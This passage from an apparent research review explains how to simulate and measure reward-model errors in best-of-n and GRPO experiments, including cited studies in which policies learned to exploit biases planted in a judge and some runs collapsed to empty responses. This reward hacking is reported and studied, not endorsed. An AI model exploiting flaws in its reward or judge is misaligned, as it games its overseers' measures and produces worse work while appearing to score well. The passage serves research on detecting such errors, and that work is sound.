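Giving similar responses similar errors does not by itself change the result of best-of-n. The candidates are independent draws from the policy, so the result depends only on the joint distribution of true reward and error across the policy's responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example in which embeddings are Gaussian, the true reward is a linear function of the embedding, and the reward model adds a linear function of irrelevant directions. Similar responses then have similar errors, yet best-of-n keeps a share 1/√(1 + s²) of the possible gain, exactly as with independent noise, and the true reward keeps rising with n.

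The results were different in their experiments with a real reward model, where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the answers and a public reward model chose among them. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. So correlated Gaussian errors do not explain the decline.

Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and used its prediction error to measure how unusual a response was. Choosing the least unusual response, without using the reward model's score, gave 80.3% and 22.1% at n = 512. The harmful errors were apparently concentrated on unusual responses. The random function above does not capture this because its σ is the same everywhere, but an experimenter could multiply it by a measure of unusualness.

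Policy training is where dependence matters, because a language model can learn a smooth error function but hardly ever frozen independent noise. Four simulated rewards can therefore separate the effects of shape and dependence:

| Shape of the error | Independent errors | Errors shared by similar responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Frozen Gaussian noise | Smooth random function |
| Rare and large | Bonus of 5 for a random 1% of responses | Bonus of 5 for the 1% with a certain feature |

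If the errors are unrelated to quality, best-of-n should give different curves for the two rows but the same curve for both columns. Policy training should also show a difference between the columns. A single random function can correlate with quality by chance, so the experimenter should draw several.

### Heavy tails, triggers and trained proxies

Heavy-tailed noise is easy to add, and the theorems on tails imply that it can make best-of-n fail even when the errors are independent. But Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, so heavy-tailed noise is more useful as a stress test than as a simulation of real reward-model error.

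GRPO also limits what a heavy-tailed test can show, because no advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1), or about 7.9 for G = 64. If one response gets an error of a million, its advantage is about 7.9 and each of the others gets about −0.13, whatever their quality. A larger error would barely change these values, so the test mainly measures how often an error is large enough to hide the quality differences within a group.

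Placing an error on a chosen trigger, such as a keyword, is almost as easy as adding Gaussian noise and can cause real overoptimisation, but the result depends on the trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies learned to exploit six of eight biases planted in a judge, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. In another study they cover, 5 of 10 runs with the same faulty judge collapsed, mostly to empty responses. A single short run with one trigger can therefore miss the problem.

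Training a proxy on gold labels doesn't require guessing the trigger. Most of the work is in scoring responses with the gold model. Aouad and colleagues scored 600,000 responses for training, and their evaluation used 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, over a million in all. They trained their weakest proxies on only 600 comparisons from two prompts, so much smaller training sets are possible. They also trained proxies on noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the gold model's ranking. They didn't train any policies, so their results don't show how quickly policy optimisation would find the proxies' errors.

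### Do simulated biases behave like human ones?

A simulated bias is only useful if people's mistakes have similar effects. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares the effects of simulated biases and real human mistakes on systems that infer a reward from demonstrations. These systems assume the demonstrator acts almost optimally, so a bias in the demonstrator distorts the inferred reward.

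One of their tasks was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The system had to infer the pad's position. In the simulations, the demonstrator either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft or had not finished learning the game. For the human data, ten people played the game. The experimenters trained a policy to imitate them and mixed it with a near-optimal policy in different proportions.

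With both simulated and human biases, the inferred position became more accurate as the assumed behaviour came closer to the demonstrator's. The human mistakes also had a consistent direction, which zero-mean noise on the controls would not have. People didn't compensate properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off centre. The simulated pilots who misjudged the engines also fell short of the pad.

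This evidence is encouraging but limited. The experiment pooled ten people into one policy, which hides differences between them, and it tested only mixtures of that policy with a near-optimal one. It found a similar relation between the size of the bias and the harm, but it did not show that a particular simulated bias predicts how much people will mislead the system. It also used demonstrations, whereas reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons.

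One theoretical reason not to match size alone is that a small discrepancy between the demonstrator and the assumed model guarantees a small error in the inferred reward only if the discrepancy's structure is restricted in some way. Hong and colleagues prove that, for tasks with continuous actions, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in KL divergence and still lead the system to infer a very wrong reward. Their proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only in tiny regions around the actions in the data. However, if the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters, the expected squared error in those parameters is at most a constant times the average divergence.

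### Measuring the errors before simulating them

An experimenter can simulate a particular reward model by measuring its errors and separately reproducing the offset, the part that depends on features, and the remainder.

1. **Collect scores.** Sample 8 responses to each of 400 prompts from the starting policy. Score each response once with the reward model and twice with a more trusted evaluator, such as two people working independently.
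2. **Put the scores on one scale.** Within prompts, divide the covariance between the reward model's score and one rating by the covariance between the two ratings. If the result is 2.5, divide the reward model's scores by 2.5. The covariance between the ratings, here 1.0, estimates the variance of the true reward.
3. **Find the offset.** Subtract the mean rating from the rescaled score. Suppose these differences have a variance of 0.80 within prompts, and their prompt averages have a variance of 0.60. Some of the 0.60 comes from averaging only 8 responses, so the offset has a variance of 0.60 − 0.80/8 = 0.50.
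4. **Find the feature part.** Regress the differences within prompts on features such as length, lists and bold text, and check the fit on other prompts. Suppose only lists matter. They appear in 20% of responses and add 1.12 points, which gives a variance of 1.12² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.20.
5. **Find the remainder.** If the two ratings of a response have an average squared difference of 0.40, each has a noise variance of 0.20 and their mean has 0.10. This is the evaluator's error, so it doesn't belong in the simulation. The remainder is 0.80 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.50.
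6. **Simulate each part.** Add one Gaussian offset per prompt with variance 0.50, or omit it for GRPO. Add 1.12 to every response with a list. Then add Gaussian noise with variance 0.50, redrawing only the portion that changes when the reward model scores the same response again. If similar responses have similar remainders, replace the frozen portion with a smooth random function.
7. **Repeat the measurement on the trained policy's responses.** Use the same prompts and evaluator, and update the simulation if the errors have changed.

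Treating all the variance of the differences as independent noise would give a σ of √1.30, or about 1.14. Excluding the offset and the evaluator's noise would reduce σ to √0.70, or about 0.84, but the simulation would still treat the preference for lists as random. By the earlier formula for a policy with one feature, after 250 responses the push towards lists is already ten times as strong as the random push from the remainder.

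The last step requires the average error as well as its variance. Suppose training raises the share of responses with lists from 20% to 90%. The variance of the feature part falls from 0.20 to 0.11 because most responses now have the same bonus. But the average error rises by 1.12 × 0.7 = 0.78. Someone who looked only at the variance would conclude that the reward had become more accurate.

Another useful check is whether the simulated reward ranks pairs as accurately as the reward model does. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a reward can have large squared error but small ranking error, or the reverse. For example, multiplying a perfect reward by ten creates large squared errors but leaves the ranking perfect, while tiny errors can reverse the order of nearly equal responses.

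The procedure misses mistakes that the evaluator shares with the reward model, because they cancel in the difference. A second reward model trained on the same preferences is therefore a poor evaluator. The procedure can also easily miss errors triggered by rare features. The 3,200 responses would include about 32 with a feature that appears in 1% of responses, but only about 3 with one that appears in 0.1%. Editing a feature into responses and scoring both versions, as Zhang and colleagues did for formatting, finds such errors more efficiently.

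### What to report, and one more run

The survey by Gupta and Joshi proposes a reporting protocol for training with imperfect verifiers. Researchers would report error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and test false positives and false negatives separately. They would also report the true reward alongside the training reward, results from both the best and the final checkpoint, variation between seeds, and results for more than one family of models. The last item matters because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

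The protocol includes a run with random rewards as a baseline. In one study that the survey covers, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, so almost any method would appear to tolerate noise well on that model and benchmark.

An experiment that adds Gaussian noise to a reward should also report:

- whether the noise is fresh or frozen, and whether it comes before or after any normalisation;
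- σ divided by the standard deviation of the true reward within a prompt;
- how accurately the noisy reward ranks responses to the same prompt;
- the group size, the KL penalty and the number of updates, with a longer run if the noisy policy is still improving;
- the source of σ, and whether the experimenter chose it before seeing the results.

The cheapest useful control is one more training run, in which a systematic error with the same variance replaces the Gaussian noise. Choose a feature that the policy can produce and that is unrelated to quality or slightly harmful. If a share q of the starting policy's responses to each prompt have it, give those responses a bonus of

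σ/√(q(1 − q)).

For σ = 0.5, the bonus is 1.67 if 10% of responses have the feature and 5 if 1% do. The prompts, seed, settings and number of steps should be the same as in the Gaussian run. With a right-or-wrong verifier, the equivalent comparison is between random false positives and false positives on a trigger, both at the same initial rate.

The experimenter should plot the true reward and the share of responses with the feature for both runs. If the feature spreads and the true reward falls only in the systematic run, the Gaussian result does not extend to exploitable errors. If the feature never spreads, the control is inconclusive, because the policy may not have discovered the bonus. A more common feature or a longer run would be a better test.
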